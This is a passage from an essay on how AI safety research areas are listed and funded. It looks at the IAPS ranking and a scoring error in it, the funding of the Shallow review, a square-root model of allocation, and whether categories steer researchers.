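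The published list of the 15 most promising sub-areas also contains a mistake. IAPS required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but the sub-areas in 11th and 12th place have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly 15 sub-areas do meet the requirement, but IAPS left out two of them, pluralistic value alignment and a sub-area on transparency and communication protocols.

A vague name can also mislead funders. IAPS recommends spending on "scalable oversight tools" in the next two years, but debate, the highest-ranked approach in its own scalable oversight category, came 32nd. The recommendation makes more sense if it refers to monitoring AI agents, which came fourth but wasn't in that category. A funder who took the term in its usual sense could fund research that the respondents thought much less promising.

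### Who pays for the Shallow review

Open Philanthropy gave Arb Research $5,000 to update the Shallow review and listed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so it treated the review as a service to the field rather than as technical research. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it later funded the 2025 edition too. The first grant was small compared with the $40 million in the 2025 call.

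The payments show that someone at the funder thought an up-to-date list was worth having, but not that its staff use the list to choose grants or had any say in the headings. The five clusters in the 2025 call look little like the headings in the review's 2023 edition or its 2024 edition, which came out only weeks before the call.

The reviewers could instead have borrowed from the funder. *Methodology* lists Open Philanthropy's call, the Alignment Project and IAPS among the other efforts to map the field. "Model psychology", a new subsection in 2025, also resembles "black-box LLM psychology", an area in the call. But Gavin had already used the phrase in 2023, so the resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing. The funder and the reviewers read many of the same papers and could easily have chosen similar names independently.

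A shared outlook may be a bigger risk than direct influence. If the grant evaluators and the reviewers move in the same circles, they could overlook the same research, and the funder would learn little from paying for a second opinion. This is a conjecture, but it fits what both groups have admitted about the limits of their lists.

### Whether categories steer research

A simple example supports the founding argument for the Shallow review, that improving an allocation requires knowing the current one. Suppose the benefit from each research area is the square root of the money it receives, in millions of pounds, so that each extra pound helps a little less than the last. Area A has £9 million and area B has £1 million. Another £1 million would add

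- √10 − √9 = 0.16 in area A
- √2 − √1 = 0.41 in area B

A funder who knows the current allocation would choose B. But suppose £5 million of A's money pays for work that could just as well count as B. If the funder counts it that way, A has £4 million and B has £6 million. Another £1 million would add 0.24 in A and 0.20 in B, so A becomes the better choice even though no money has moved. Knowing the current allocation helps only if the areas separate work that really differs.

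Funders can avoid part of this problem by assessing each project instead of each area. UK AISI offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund, and asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A reviewer can try to judge that without deciding which family the project belongs to. Gavin said that directing donations wasn't the main purpose of his list, and instead recommended several funds whose staff specialise in choosing good work.

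One worry about naming a research area is that people will move into it because it is easy to explain and fund. In 2023 Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability already had enough researchers. He thought it was an excellent way into the field because beginners could find plenty of projects that others had prepared. He also expected the word "alignment" to attract opportunists now that it brought money and goodwill.

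IAPS argued for a list on similar grounds, warning that without one, funders might favour the best-known laboratories and whatever approach was popular over less publicised work. That is a fair point, since funders have habits even without written categories. But a survey of authors who have already published in each area may also reflect what is popular.

There is little evidence on how far researchers follow the categories. Open Philanthropy's stars show that it wanted to steer researchers, and the 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that many people will write a proposal for a published set of areas. Neither shows what researchers would have worked on otherwise. No one seems to have published a comparison of how fast research on starred and unstarred topics grew before and after the 2025 call. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because Open Philanthropy may have starred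 topics that were already growing.

Application requirements may contribute more than research categories to funders' preference for work that is easy to describe. UK AISI asked applicants for clear objectives, expected results with dates, and a plan for getting the findings used. Someone with a promising but half-formed idea would struggle to provide these even if the funder had no list of research areas.

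Both large calls were open to work outside their lists. UK AISI welcomed any project that addressed its two goals and pointed applicants to other organisations' lists for ideas, though its form still required them to choose an area. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research that fitted none of its 21 areas, but gave priority to research that fitted one. One area, "new moonshots", was for unfamiliar plans, and Open Philanthropy set a high bar for them. This was reasonable, since most such plans will probably fail, but it meant that people with the least familiar ideas had to make the strongest case for funding.

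Funding people without tying them to a topic may be a more effective protection. Open Philanthropy's call included general support for existing research organisations and money for new academics to set up a laboratory. Researchers with these grants are usually freer to change direction when an idea fails, including towards work that has no name yet.
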